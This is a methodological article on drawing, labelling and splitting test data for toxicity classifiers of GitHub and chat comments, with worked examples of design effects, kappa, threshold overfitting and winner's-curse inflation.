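All five search methods found toxic comments more often than random sampling did, though most of the comments they returned were harmless. They also found different kinds of toxicity. The choice of search method therefore affects which comments end up in the test set, which can raise or lower the measured recall and false-positive rate.

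#### Locked threads

GitHub lets maintainers lock a discussion and give a reason, such as "resolved", "off-topic" or "too heated". Raman and colleagues searched 118,629 projects and found 294,805 locked issues, of which 654 were marked "too heated". The other locks are weak evidence of toxicity. In the 79 projects that Ferreira and colleagues studied, bots placed 61.61% of the locks, often because a discussion had gone quiet.

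The "too heated" label can help researchers find uncivil comments, but they still need to read the threads. Of 205 issues with that label, a third contained no uncivil comment, and only 8.82% of the comments across all 205 were uncivil. Some maintainers may have locked a thread before it turned uncivil.

Locked threads over-represent conflicts that grew until a maintainer stepped in, and under-represent insults that everyone ignored and perhaps those that maintainers wrote themselves. If a classifier detects open conflict more reliably than quiet contempt, its recall on locked threads will be too high. Its false-positive rate will probably be too high as well, because harmless comments written during an argument are harder to classify than a typical bug report.

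#### Keyword search

Raman and colleagues also searched for replies in which a maintainer used the word "attitude", as in "What kind of attitude is that?" This can find toxic comments whatever their wording, whereas searching for swear words would select comments that a classifier can recognise by vocabulary and so inflate recall. But searching the replies still favours misconduct that someone rebuked in public, and the rebuke can reveal the correct label if the classifier reads the whole thread.

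The choice of search words can also change which kinds of behaviour the test covers. Before building Etor, Win and colleagues collected examples by searching for "ethic" and related words such as "unfair" and "unprofessional". They found 1,235 issues and pull requests and kept 316 that described unethical behaviour. About half concerned copyright or licensing, and only seven concerned offensive language. People seldom call an insult "unethical", so recall on these 316 cases would barely measure how well a classifier detects insults.

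#### Another classifier as a filter

Some researchers have a model propose toxic comments and people confirm them. Imran and colleagues started from threads that others had annotated for incivility, asked GPT-4o which of the uncivil comments were toxic, and checked the 832 it picked. Toxic comments that GPT-4o missed never reached the human checkers, so a test set built this way overstates the recall of GPT-4o, and probably of similar models that would miss the same comments. Miller and colleagues report a related bias towards strong language in their own detector.

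#### Neighbouring threads as negatives

A test set also needs harmless comments. If the toxic comments come from projects with heated discussions and the harmless ones from projects with calm discussions, a classifier can score well by recognizing the project instead of the toxicity. Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Ahead*, avoided this by taking up to 15 threads from just before and 15 from just after each toxic thread in the same repository. These matched negatives share the project's vocabulary, regular participants and current disputes.

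However, two annotators read 230 of these neighbours and judged 23 (10%) to be toxic. In their earlier study, the same group found 27 toxic threads among 723 neighbours (4%), but they had excluded threads locked as too heated and read only the comments that GPT-4o flagged. Both shares are several times higher than the rate on GitHub as a whole, so toxicity seems to cluster in particular places and weeks.

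A researcher who assumed that all neighbours were harmless would count correct flags as errors. Suppose the invented classifier from the first section, with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, is run on 1,000 neighbours, of which 100 are toxic. It flags 80 of the toxic ones and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. If every neighbour is labelled harmless, its false-positive rate appears to be 12.5% instead of 5%. Even after people have checked the labels, the false-positive rate is likely to be higher on neighbours than on ordinary comments, because most neighbours come from troubled projects.

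#### Synthetic text

Synthetic violations over-represent textbook examples, as the conduct study showed, so they tend to raise measured recall. They don't affect the false-positive rate unless the harmless comments are synthetic too. Synthetic text is more useful as a separate check on categories for which real examples are almost impossible to collect, such as the publication of someone's home address. Testing on real cases of this kind would also spread the harm.

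#### Random sampling

A random sample of comments gives unbiased estimates of both recall and the false-positive rate. But with only two or three toxic comments in the sample, the recall estimate will be far too uncertain. The false-positive rate will be more precise because nearly every comment in the sample is harmless. It makes sense to estimate the false-positive rate from the random sample and recall from several searches, reporting recall separately for each search.

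### What Raman and colleagues' data contain

Raman and colleagues' dataset combines several of these choices in one set of labels. Their two searches, for heated locks and for "attitude", produced 386 threads, of which 167 had at least one toxic comment. They then added 225 of the 300 random threads to make the training data more realistic. Later papers describe the collection as 167 toxic and 444 harmless threads, so 219 of the harmless threads appear to have come from the searches and 225 from the random draw. A single false-positive rate for all 444 would average over two very different kinds of thread.

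The enrichment affected the published scores. On a held-out half of the labelled data, 75% of the classifier's flags were correct. When Raman and colleagues ran it on 100,000 random issues and read 100 of those it flagged, 50% of the flags were correct. The lower base rate among random issues could explain the drop.

Other researchers have often reused the data. Mishra and Chatterjee (2023), in *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub*, tested prompts on 1,597 of the comments, and Imran et al. and Rahman et al. used the threads for external validation. A prompt that does well in all these tests has therefore been tested on only one selection of heated threads from 2012 to 2018.

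Reusing a dataset can also add filters. Ehsani, Rezapour and Chatterjee (2024), in *Analyzing Toxicity in Open Source Software Communications*, randomly cut the 1,496 harmless comments to 303, three for each toxic one, which changes only the base rate. For a second test, they kept only threads of up to 1,700 characters, which left 58 of 194. A length limit is riskier. In Imran and colleagues' earlier study, the median toxic thread had 11 comments and the median harmless one had 6, so the limit may have removed many long discussions that slowly became toxic.

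### Why repositories count for more than comments

Comments from the same repository share jargon, regular participants and a style of criticism, so a classifier that misclassifies one is more likely to misclassify another. Each additional comment from the same repository therefore adds less information than a comment from a new one.

Suppose a test set has *m* comments from each of several repositories. Score each comment 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let σ² be the variance of that score. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the scores of two comments from the same repository, and assume that scores from different repositories are unrelated. The number of errors in one repository then has variance *m*σ² from the individual comments, plus *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. With independent comments, only the first part would remain. The ratio of the two variances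 is the design effect:

**design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ**

The effective sample size is the number of comments divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent comments that would estimate the error rate as precisely. The next table assumes a ρ of 0.02 and 2,000 comments in total.

| Repositories | Comments from each | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 20.98 | 95 |
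| 10 | 200 | 4.98 | 402 |
| 50 | 40 | 1.78 | 1,124 |
| 340 | about 6 | 1.10 | 1,822 |

Even a correlation of 0.02 between comments from the same repository makes 2,000 comments, 1,000 from each of two repositories, equivalent to only about 95 independent ones. If the classifier is right 81% of the time, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points with two repositories and under 2 points if the 2,000 comments are spread across 340.

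Labelling more comments from the same repositories cannot solve this. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of repositories divided by ρ, so two repositories can never provide more information than 100 independent comments. Adding a third raises the limit to 150.

The value of 0.02 for ρ is an assumption, and two repositories are far too few to estimate it from the data. With a ρ of 0.005, the two repositories would be equivalent to 334 independent comments, and with 0.10 to only 20. Over the same range, the 340 repositories would be equivalent to between about 1,340 and 1,950, so the wider sample also depends much less on the researcher's guess.

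The effective sample size shrinks further when repositories contribute unequal numbers of comments, because *m* in the formula becomes the sum of the squared comment counts divided by the total number of comments. With 20 comments from each of 100 repositories, the effective sample size is about 1,450. If one repository supplies half of the 2,000 comments and the other 99 share the rest equally, it drops to about 180. A cap on the number of comments per repository prevents this.

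Recall needs its own calculation, because only toxic comments count towards it. A hundred toxic comments from five long quarrels may give no more information than very few independent ones. In an extreme case from Ferreira and colleagues' data, most of the "too heated" threads that maintainers had locked for being off-topic came from one project, the code editor VS Code, and were about a Santa hat. The VS Code team had replaced the hat on an icon in December 2019 after a complaint, and angry users flooded the project with mocking posts.

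### Splitting by group and by date

When development data and held-out data come from one collection, the simplest way to divide it is to assign each comment at random. Ehsani and colleagues did roughly this with cross-validation on five parts, or folds. They kept the share of toxic comments equal in every fold but do not mention keeping threads together. With random assignment to five folds, two comments from the same thread end up in different folds four times out of five.

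When comments from the same group are split between the development and test sets, whoever rewrites the prompt learns things from the development comments that also help with related comments in the test set. A grouped split prevents this by keeping all comments from a group in the same set.

**Splitting by thread** stops the same text from appearing in both the development and test data. In Imran and colleagues' earlier study, 27% of the comments in toxic threads quoted someone, compared with 12% in harmless ones. If the data were split by comment, an insult in the development data could reappear in the test data, quoted in a reply that objects to it. More than half of the toxic threads also had more than one toxic comment, often from the same quarrel.

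**Splitting by repository** keeps prompt rules that fit only one project's vocabulary from raising the test score. In the game NetHack, for instance, "genocide" is the name of a magic scroll, and Win and colleagues' examples include a request to rename it. A prompt author who saw that request might add an exception for the scroll. The exception would help with later NetHack comments but not with comments from other projects, yet a split by thread would make it look like a general improvement.

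**Splitting by author** stops the prompt from being tuned to individuals. Rahman and colleagues found 16 people who each took part in at least ten toxic conversations and together appeared in a quarter of the toxic conversations in the corpus. If a rule in the prompt is based on one maintainer's sarcasm, testing it on that maintainer's other comments will make it look better than it is. People also move between projects, so splitting by repository does not fully separate authors.

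Splitting the data by date, with all development data before a cut-off and all test data after it, stops knowledge of a particular dispute from helping in the test. Fifteen of the 205 "too heated" issues that Ferreira and colleagues read were about renaming, mostly of terms such as "master" and "whitelist". Many projects had this argument at around the same time, so splitting by repository would put it in both the development and test data. Splitting by date also matches how people use a classifier, since the comments it classifies are always newer than its prompt. The test period should last several months, because Rahman and colleagues found that the monthly rate of toxic conversations varied between 0.62% and 1.08%.

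Combining all of these splits leaves less data. A workable order is to assign whole repositories first, which keeps their threads intact, then apply the cut-off date, and finally drop test comments by anyone who also appears in the development data. The last step may remove the most active participants, whom a moderator will encounter, so scores are worth reporting both with and without their comments.

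### A procedure for choosing sources

1. Write the target population in one sentence, with platform, kind of message, language and period, and specify whether it includes comments that moderators later removed.
2. Build the sampling frame and record how many projects and comments remain after each filter. If a filter is not part of the sentence, drop it or add it to the sentence.
3. Exclude every repository that anyone read while writing the prompt. Start the test period after the newest development comment.
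4. Divide the remaining repositories by size, ownership and moderation, and draw at random from each group. Then draw a few random comments from each repository. Ten comments from each of 300 repositories make 3,000, worth about 2,540 independent ones if ρ is 0.02.
5. Record each comment's chance of selection. Ten comments from a small project stand for fewer comments than ten from a large one, so site-wide rates need weights.
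6. Search for additional toxic comments with at least two methods that have different biases, such as heated locks and a keyword in replies. Limit how many come from one place. Miller and colleagues allowed at most two toxic issues per repository.
7. Label each comment with the method that found it. Calculate the false-positive rate from the random comments alone, and recall separately for each method. Harmless comments from heated or neighbouring threads can provide a second, harder false-positive rate.
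8. If the claim covers several platforms, repeat the steps on each and keep the results apart.
9. Publish the selection code and its random seed. For *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, the researchers sorted repositories by a scrambled code computed from each identifier and a fixed seed, then took the first 1,000 in each band, so that anyone with the same list can draw the same sample.

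## Defining and labelling toxic or unethical text in the test data

The labels in even a well-drawn sample depend on how toxic or unethical text is defined. If a classifier does well on its author's dataset and badly on a new one, it may be making more mistakes, or it may be applying its definition as well as before to comments labelled under a different one. A low score doesn't show which. If the classifier is at fault, it needs improving, but if the definitions differ, someone has to decide which one the moderators want.

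### One label, several meanings

Mandl and colleagues' 2021 definition of hate speech covers groups defined by social status, and they give "all poor people are stupid" as an example. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of sentences for testing hate-speech detectors, counts only abuse of protected groups as hate speech, and its list of those groups leaves out the poor. A classifier that flags "all poor people are stupid" as hate speech is therefore correct under the first definition but not the second.

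Studies of software discussions disagree in the same way. Zhuo and colleagues adopt a definition under which any swearing makes a conversation toxic. They discuss a GitHub comment that calls an anti-cheat feature "a pain in the ass", and accept that some readers would find the phrase harmless. Tian, Bao and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Detecting Toxicities in Developer Online Chatrooms*, labelled discussion threads from Gitter, a developer chat service. They count swearing as toxic only if it makes up more than 20% of a discussion or is clearly malicious, so the GitHub comment would not count as toxic under their definition.

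Yet Tian and colleagues' definition is broader in other respects, because it includes complaints and spam. Spam appears in 26 of their 101 toxic threads. The invented prompt in the first section covers comments that insult, threaten or demean a person, so a classifier using it should ignore off-topic advertising. If none of the 26 threads contains anything that the prompt covers, a classifier that applied it perfectly would have a recall of at most 74% on these labels.

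Two datasets can also use the same name for different things. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review, reports that "hate speech" in one widely used Twitter dataset is very different from that in another, and that classifiers transfer poorly between the two. Some datasets do not document an exact definition. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) compared four hate-speech datasets in *To Jev or Not?* and had to borrow a definition for one of them from an older dataset with the same three classes. Of the other three, one has a definition that excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual, while another covers attacks based on any innate characteristic.

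### Putting the dataset's definition in the prompt

With a prompt-based classifier, pasting the new dataset's definition into the prompt seems like an easy solution. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested how much this helps. They collected 20 definitions, two of them written by chatbots, and broke them down into 14 elements, such as the target, a list of protected attributes, or a mention of implicit hate. They then recombined the elements into new definitions with uniform wording. Three small open models, given no worked examples, classified 3,901 texts from each of three datasets: HateCheck, Learning from the Worst (texts that people wrote to fool a classifier) and Measuring Hate Speech (real social media comments). About 68% of the texts in each sample were hateful.

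The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for other texts, multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Model | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best of 18 definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Llama-3-8B | 84.82 | 76.72 | 80.14 |
| HateCheck | Mistral-7B | 78.57 | 75.10 | 81.69 |
| HateCheck | Flan-T5-XL | 72.18 | 75.95 | 76.29 |
| Learning from the Worst | Llama-3-8B | 72.07 | 73.86 | 74.24 |
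| Learning from the Worst | Mistral-7B | 56.05 | 53.83 | 62.17 |
| Learning from the Worst | Flan-T5-XL | 60.99 | 62.43 | 64.19 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Llama-3-8B | 75.94 | 74.17 | 74.67 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Mistral-7B | 79.12 | 77.10 | 78.22 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Flan-T5-XL | 74.21 | 74.79 | 75.54 |

The dataset's own definition raised the score in four of the nine cases and lowered it in five. The scores in the last column are biased upward because the best definition was chosen on the same texts used to compute the score, yet they beat the prompt without a definition in only six cases. A definition that suited one model did not necessarily suit another. On HateCheck, adding a list of attributes, the possible consequences of hate speech and a note on implicit hate gave Mistral its best score and Llama its worst.

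Adding to a definition can correct a particular kind of mistake without raising the overall score. When Melis and colleagues told Mistral that attacks on someone's personality or ideas are not hate speech, its error rate on misleading but harmless HateCheck sentences fell from 34.81% to 23.26%.

These models are old and small, but newer ones show a similar pattern. Paschalides and colleagues ran a range of classifiers, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, with and without each dataset's definition and label descriptions. Including them changed up to 28% of a model's answers. Agreement with the dataset's labels improved significantly in 29% of the comparisons and worsened significantly in another 29%.

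One explanation is that a model has already learned a concept of toxicity, which a definition only partly replaces. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, deliberately gave nine models definitions from the wrong dataset. Narrow definitions, which require an attack on someone's identity, led the models to flag 7 to 12 percentage points too few texts, and most of the broad ones led them to flag 5 to 13 points too many. The definitions clearly affected the labels, but definitions, examples and automatic prompt optimisation together corrected only 34.8% of the errors that the models made when given just the name of the task. Accuracy was even slightly higher with one of the wrong definitions than with the right one (82.6% against 82.0%).

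The models' stated confidence averaged between 85% and 91% whether the definition was right or wrong, so it can't be used to detect a mismatch. A higher score after adding a definition to the prompt doesn't prove that the model follows it, either, since the change may have moved the model's own concept of the category closer to the labels by chance.

### When the definition is shared and the labels still differ

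*"You" Is Not Toxic* uses Civil Comments, an archive of comments on news sites that crowd workers have rated for toxicity. To remove the most obvious source of mismatch between model and raters, the researchers gave Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, the same four-level question and definitions that the raters had used. Haiku called 22% of 1.25 million comments toxic. By the raters' labels, 7.6% were toxic, counting a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters said it was.

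In a 5% sample, Haiku flagged 65% of the comments that were toxic by the raters' labels and 19% of the others. Because so few comments were toxic, only about 22% of the comments it flagged were toxic by those labels. The kappa between the raters' labels and the language models' labels ranged from 0.10 to 0.33. The kappa between a single rater and the majority of the other raters was 0.43, which is higher than for any of the models but still low, so part of the disagreement comes from the human labels.

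Some of the disagreement with the raters' labels also comes from the models' tendency to flag harmless comments that use "you" often. Among comments the raters labelled harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related form and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

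The pattern was just as strong among comments that no rater had marked as toxic, insulting or otherwise abusive, where Haiku's false-positive rate still rose from 8% to 43%. This is some evidence against the explanation that Haiku detects rudeness the raters missed. Editing the comments gave more direct evidence, as rewriting "you" in the third person lowered Haiku's flag rate on clearly harmless replies deep in a thread from 28.4% to 19.5%. This evidence is incomplete because no person rated the edited versions.

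The error can also distort research findings. Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often, so Haiku's labels show toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points per reply level, while the raters' labels show it falling by 0.12. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made this false trend worse.

The same researchers also measured what happens when the question does not match the labels. On Reddit conversations labelled for hate speech, Haiku flagged 33.1% of the non-hateful comments when asked about toxicity and 5.8% when asked about hate speech. On Gab, a lightly moderated social network, the figures were 37.5% and 12.6%. Most of the apparent false alarms disappeared when the question matched the labels, as one would expect, since an insult can be toxic without being hateful. Even with matching questions, Haiku flagged harmless comments containing "you" more often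 than other harmless comments, by 3 to 8 percentage points across four forums.

### From a written guide to a final label

Labelling starts with a written guide, which needs a definition of toxic or unethical text, rules for difficult cases, and examples that do and don't meet the definition. Zhuo and colleagues describe a guide for software discussions that classifies insults to a person's work as toxic but exempts people who call themselves or their own code "stupid". Without that rule, two careful annotators could disagree on hundreds of comments.

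The guide also has to specify what annotators see. A second group of raters labelled some Civil Comments replies with the preceding comment visible and called 1.2% toxic. The original raters, who had seen each reply alone, called 7.2% toxic. The change of raters may explain some of that gap. Context can also reveal toxicity. In one Gitter thread, a beginner asks for help with Python and is told "google your question" and "this is gitter not google". Tian and colleagues judged this toxic because it dismisses a newcomer, which is hard to tell from either reply alone. If annotators read the whole thread and the classifier reads one comment, some of the classifier's errors will be due to missing information.

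That example also shows why annotators should know the community. Someone who has used developer chatrooms can tell a brusque but normal pointer from a put-down, and knows that "dumps" is a Python function. But regulars may have stopped noticing the rudeness that drives newcomers away. Pairing a regular with a newcomer would reveal differences in how they judge the same message.

In Tian and colleagues' study, two annotators first coded 30% of the threads separately, compared their decisions and wrote a guide based on them. They then labelled the rest independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Their kappa was 0.75. The work took 672 person-hours for 5,158 threads, or about eight minutes of labour per thread.

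Independence means that annotators see neither each other's labels nor the classifier's. Kappa then shows how consistently they apply the guide. If *P*o is the share of comments on which they agree and *P*e is the share expected by chance, then

**kappa = (*P*o − *P*e) / (1 − *P*e)**

Suppose two annotators label 1,000 comments. They agree that 80 are toxic and 820 are harmless, and each labels another 50 toxic that the other labels harmless, so they agree on 90%. Since each labels 13% toxic, chance agreement is 0.13² + 0.87², or 0.774, and kappa is 0.126 / 0.226, or 0.56. A low kappa during a pilot is a reason to revise the guide and repeat the pilot with new comments. A low kappa from the final labelling should be reported unchanged.

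Discussion is an easy way to resolve disputes, but the more senior or stubborn annotator may win. Alternatively, a third person can label the disputed items without knowing the earlier answers. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) did this for a sample of 98 items, using a rule fixed in advance that an item went to the third person whenever the two annotators and the classifier were not unanimous. That person labelled 15 items and disagreed with the classifier on 6 of them.

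Rechecking only the items where the classifier's answer differs from the label can raise the classifier's score but never lower it. Each correction turns a classifier error into a success, while label mistakes that match the classifier's answer stay in place.

### What to do with disputed comments

In the example above, the annotators disagreed on 100 of the 1,000 comments. Suppose a third person judges 40 of these toxic and 60 harmless, and the same classifier then labels all 1,000.

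| | Agreed comments | Disputed comments | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, flagged | 72 of 80 | 20 of 40 | 92 of 120 |
| Harmless, flagged | 37 of 820 | 20 of 60 | 57 of 880 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 60.0% | 91.5% |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

If the researchers drop the disputed comments, accuracy rises from 91.5% to 95% and recall from 0.77 to 0.90, although the classifier hasn't changed. Recall gains more because a third of the toxic comments were disputed, compared with 7% of the harmless ones.

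Real data behave similarly. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) divided a test set of offensive language by how much annotators agreed and found a "dramatic drop" in F1 as agreement fell. It warns that a test set without ambiguous texts can produce high scores simply because it is easier. The conduct study dropped about one comment in ten for lack of agreement, so its scores apply only to comments on which two people agreed.

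Removing disputed items can still be the right choice for a diagnostic test. For HateCheck, five annotators checked each of 3,901 candidate sentences, and 173 were removed because they, or others built from the same template, had too little agreement. HateCheck tests whether a detector can handle clear cases of, say, a negated insult, and an ambiguous sentence would not show that. A test meant to predict performance on a real site should keep the disputed comments and report scores with and without them.

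Sometimes it is better to keep the whole distribution of votes than to settle the dispute. Two thirds of the Civil Comments posts have four raters, and a post that two of them call toxic gets the same "toxic" label as one that all four do. If three of ten raters call a comment toxic, a classifier that outputs 30 on a 100-point scale matches their share exactly, and one that outputs 90 has a squared error of (0.9 − 0.3)², or 0.36. Averaging this error over all comments gives a score that needs no majority label.

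This approach suits classifiers that rank comments for human review, and subjects on which groups of readers see the same words differently. A majority vote can hide the view of a small group that the comment targets. The approach is less suited to clear rules, such as a ban on publishing someone's home address, because a split vote there probably means that someone misread the comment or the guide.

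Vote distributions need several annotators per comment, and they reflect carelessness as well as opinion. *NUTMEG* (2025) offers a statistical method for separating the two. In simulations, its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence. The method was less accurate for the minority group, and some items had too few minority annotators for it to distinguish real disagreement from random answers. If a comment has only two annotators and they disagree, a researcher can do little more than mark it as disputed.

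### Labels that a model helped to make

Labelling is slow, so researchers often ask a language model to suggest labels and have people check them. If they then use the labels to score that model or a similar one, the test is partly circular.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how model suggestions affect human labels in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, annotators assigned 20 themes to 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

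The suggestions did not save time, and annotators adopted them even when told they came from an AI. Schroeder and colleagues add that showing everyone the same suggestions raises agreement between annotators, so a high kappa cannot rule out that the suggestions influenced the labels. The annotators were crowd workers identifying themes rather than toxicity, and trained moderators might be less easily influenced.

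Using a different model for the suggestions doesn't fully solve the problem. When Schroeder and colleagues scored Llama against GPT-4's labels, its F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.44 against labels from unaided people. The two models differ from human judgement in some of the same ways, so labels based on one will inflate the other's score.

Tian and colleagues' Gitter data have a related weakness. The researchers used existing detectors to choose chatrooms with many likely toxic threads, then showed the annotators the detectors' output for reference. They later used the annotators' labels to compare their own detector with the existing ones. If the output swayed the annotators, the existing detectors' scores are too high and the new detector's lead is larger than it appears.

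Using a model to pre-select comments, as with GPT-4o in the derailment study, inflates recall even if the people who check the labels are independent. Suppose a model picks 200 of 10,000 comments as possibly toxic and people confirm 150. If the test set contains no other toxic comments, the same model will have a recall of 100% on it.

Blind labelling of a random sample of unselected comments gives an estimate of how many toxic ones the selection missed. Suppose annotators read 500 of the remaining 9,800 comments, mixed with selected ones so that they cannot tell which are which, and find that five of the 500 are toxic. That rate of 1% suggests about 98 missed comments in total. Added to the 150 already found, this gives a recall of 150 out of 248, or 60%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only five cases, but even the upper end of its 95% interval, which runs from about 40% to 82%,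 is far below 100%.

Suggested labels need a similar check. New annotators label a random part of the test set without suggestions, and the researcher scores the classifier against both sets of labels. A large gap like the one Schroeder and colleagues found means that the assisted labels are unfit for testing that model. Some dependence may remain even after a careful blind check. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* used a blind second annotator and a blind third judge, but it does not call its labels independent of the classifier, because the classifier had influenced which items were sampled.

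### Relabelling the target data

A researcher can relabel part of a new dataset to find out whether a poor score comes from the classifier or from a difference in definitions. Annotators label a random sample of the new (target) data under the source definition, the one the prompt was written for, without seeing the original labels or the classifier's answers. The researcher then scores the classifier's existing answers against the new labels.

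Suppose a classifier had a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 on the source data, and the sample contains 500 target comments, of which 100 were originally labelled toxic and 400 harmless. Relabelling the sample under the source definition changes 40 of the toxic labels to harmless, perhaps because those comments are spam, and 10 of the harmless labels to toxic.

| | Original target labels | New labels, source definition |
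|---|---|---|
| Toxic, flagged | 50 of 100 | 54 of 70 |
| Harmless, flagged | 20 of 400 | 16 of 430 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The classifier flagged the same 70 comments in both columns. Relabelling recovers 27 of the 30 percentage points of recall it lost from source to target, so most of the drop comes from the definition. The other three points are well within sampling error, because a recall of 54 out of 70 has a 95% interval of about 66% to 85%. If recall had stayed near 0.50 under the new labels, the classifier itself would be failing on the target comments, for example because people there insult each other in ways it does not recognise.

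The new annotators may be stricter or more lenient than those who labelled the source data, which would look like a difference in definition. To check this, they can relabel about a hundred source comments, mixed in with the others. If they often disagree with the source labels, researchers cannot use the test to tell a difference in strictness from a difference in definition until the guide is clearer.

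A second group can relabel the sample using the target dataset's definition. If their labels differ much from the originals, the dataset does not follow that definition consistently. This is a real possibility. *DefVerify* (2024), which proposes a way to check whether hate-speech models reflect their dataset's definition, cites earlier work that found doubtful labels in a well-known dataset.

Putting the target's definition in the prompt and running the classifier again is quicker, but it tests a new classifier rather than the original one. As the experiments with definitions showed, the new classifier's score may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the definition's meaning. If relabelling shows that the definitions differ and the moderators prefer the target's, the prompt needs to be rewritten and then tested on fresh data.

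## Keeping the test data apart from the writing of the prompt

Labelled comments influence prompts in several ways, some of which are easy to overlook. Putting the held-out comments in a separate file and not opening it may therefore not be enough to keep them from influencing the prompt.

### How test data influence a prompt

The most obvious way for test data to get into the prompt is through rules, when an author reads the comments that the classifier got wrong and adds an instruction to correct those errors, as happened with the "Karen" comment. Using a labelled comment as a worked example in the prompt is even more direct. If the comment also stays in the test set, the prompt gives the model the answer, and changing the names doesn't solve this. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 read labelled items and then rewrite prompts. They forbade it to reuse an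 item's scenario, even in paraphrase, because the model that follows the prompt would recognise the story.

An author who never reads a test comment can still fit the classifier to the test set by using test scores to choose among versions of the prompt or to set the decision threshold. Suppose a test set has 20 toxic comments, and the classifier catches 16 of them with a threshold of 50. Two of the four it misses have scores of 43 and 46, and no harmless comment scores between 43 and 50. Lowering the threshold to 43 raises recall from 0.80 to 0.90 without adding any false alarms. In the next sample, the missed comments will have different scores, and some harmless comments will probably score between 43 and 50.

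Choosing a model by its results on the test data has the same effect. Dev and colleagues compared six models on 320 comments and kept three. Mistral 7B came third with a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.171, and DeepSeek V3 came fourth with 0.165. A different sample of 320 comments could easily have reversed that order.

### The luckiest of 20 prompts

Suppose an author writes 20 prompts that are equally good, each classifying 85% of all comments correctly. Their scores on a sample of *n* comments will still differ by luck. The standard error of one score is the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 / *n*, which is 5.0 percentage points for 50 comments. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score overstates the true accuracy by about

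**1.87 × sqrt(0.85 × 0.15 / *n*)**

The table uses the sizes of the conduct study's two refinement sets, 50 and 500, and of the dataset used by Dev and colleagues, 1,440.

| Comments | Standard error of one score | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, errors correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0 points | about 9 points | about 5 points |
| 500 | 1.6 points | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |
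| 1,440 | 0.9 points | 1.8 points | 0.9 points |

On 50 comments, the highest-scoring prompt appears to be about 94% accurate, although its true accuracy is no better than that of the other 19. The last column is more realistic because versions of one prompt tend to fail on the same comments. Luck that affects all versions equally does not change which one scores highest. If the correlation between any two prompts' errors is ρ, the inflation in the top score is multiplied by sqrt(1 − ρ), which is one half when ρ is 0.75.

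The number of comments affects the inflation more than the number of prompts does. Trying 100 prompts instead of 20 raises the multiplier only from 1.87 to 2.51, while cutting the sample from 500 comments to 50 more than triples the inflation.

Real versions also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case. If σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects of *K* candidates, κ is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws (1.87 for 20), and *h*² is the share of the measured variance that reflects real differences, then the best candidate's gain is overstated on average by

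**(1 − *h*²) × σ × κ**

plus a second term that is zero on a fresh selection set. If half the variance is real, half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is luck. With *h*² at zero, the formula reduces to the case of 20 equally good prompts.

Keeping only the revisions that seem to help makes the problem worse when most revisions are harmful. Suppose a revision lowers accuracy by 2 points, and the measurement has a standard error of 2 points. About one time in six, the revision will look like an improvement and the prompt's author will keep it. By the same paper's calculation, the measured effect in those cases is about 3 points too high on average, so a revision that lowers accuracy by 2 points appears to raise it by about 1.

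Noise of this size occurs in real prompt searches. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a search that scored nine candidate prompts on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. Even if no candidate had truly been better than the starting prompt, the best of nine would typically have led by 2.6 points. The observed lead was 1.3 points, which is weak evidence of improvement. A second search method accepted one of 20 edits on the same dataset. That edit raised F1 from 0.620 to 0.776 on the selection set but lowered it by 3.22 points on held-out questions. On a set of mathematics problems, however, both methods' gains carried over to held-out data. A gain on development data can therefore be real, but the development score alone is not enough to tell.

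### A guarantee, and when it fails

It is also possible to limit how far off the scores can be in a bad case. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that one prompt's score on *n* independent comments misses its true accuracy by more than *t* is at most 2 × exp(−2*nt*²). With *k* prompts, the chance that at least one of them misses by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability *d* and solving for *t* gives

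**t = sqrt(ln(2*k*/*d*) / (2*n*))**

With probability at least 1 − *d*, all *k* scores are within *t* of their true values, including the score of whichever prompt the author picks. For 20 prompts and *d* = 0.05, *t* is 26 points with 50 comments, 8.2 with 500 and 4.8 with 1,440. These margins are wider than the average inflation because they also cover unlucky samples.

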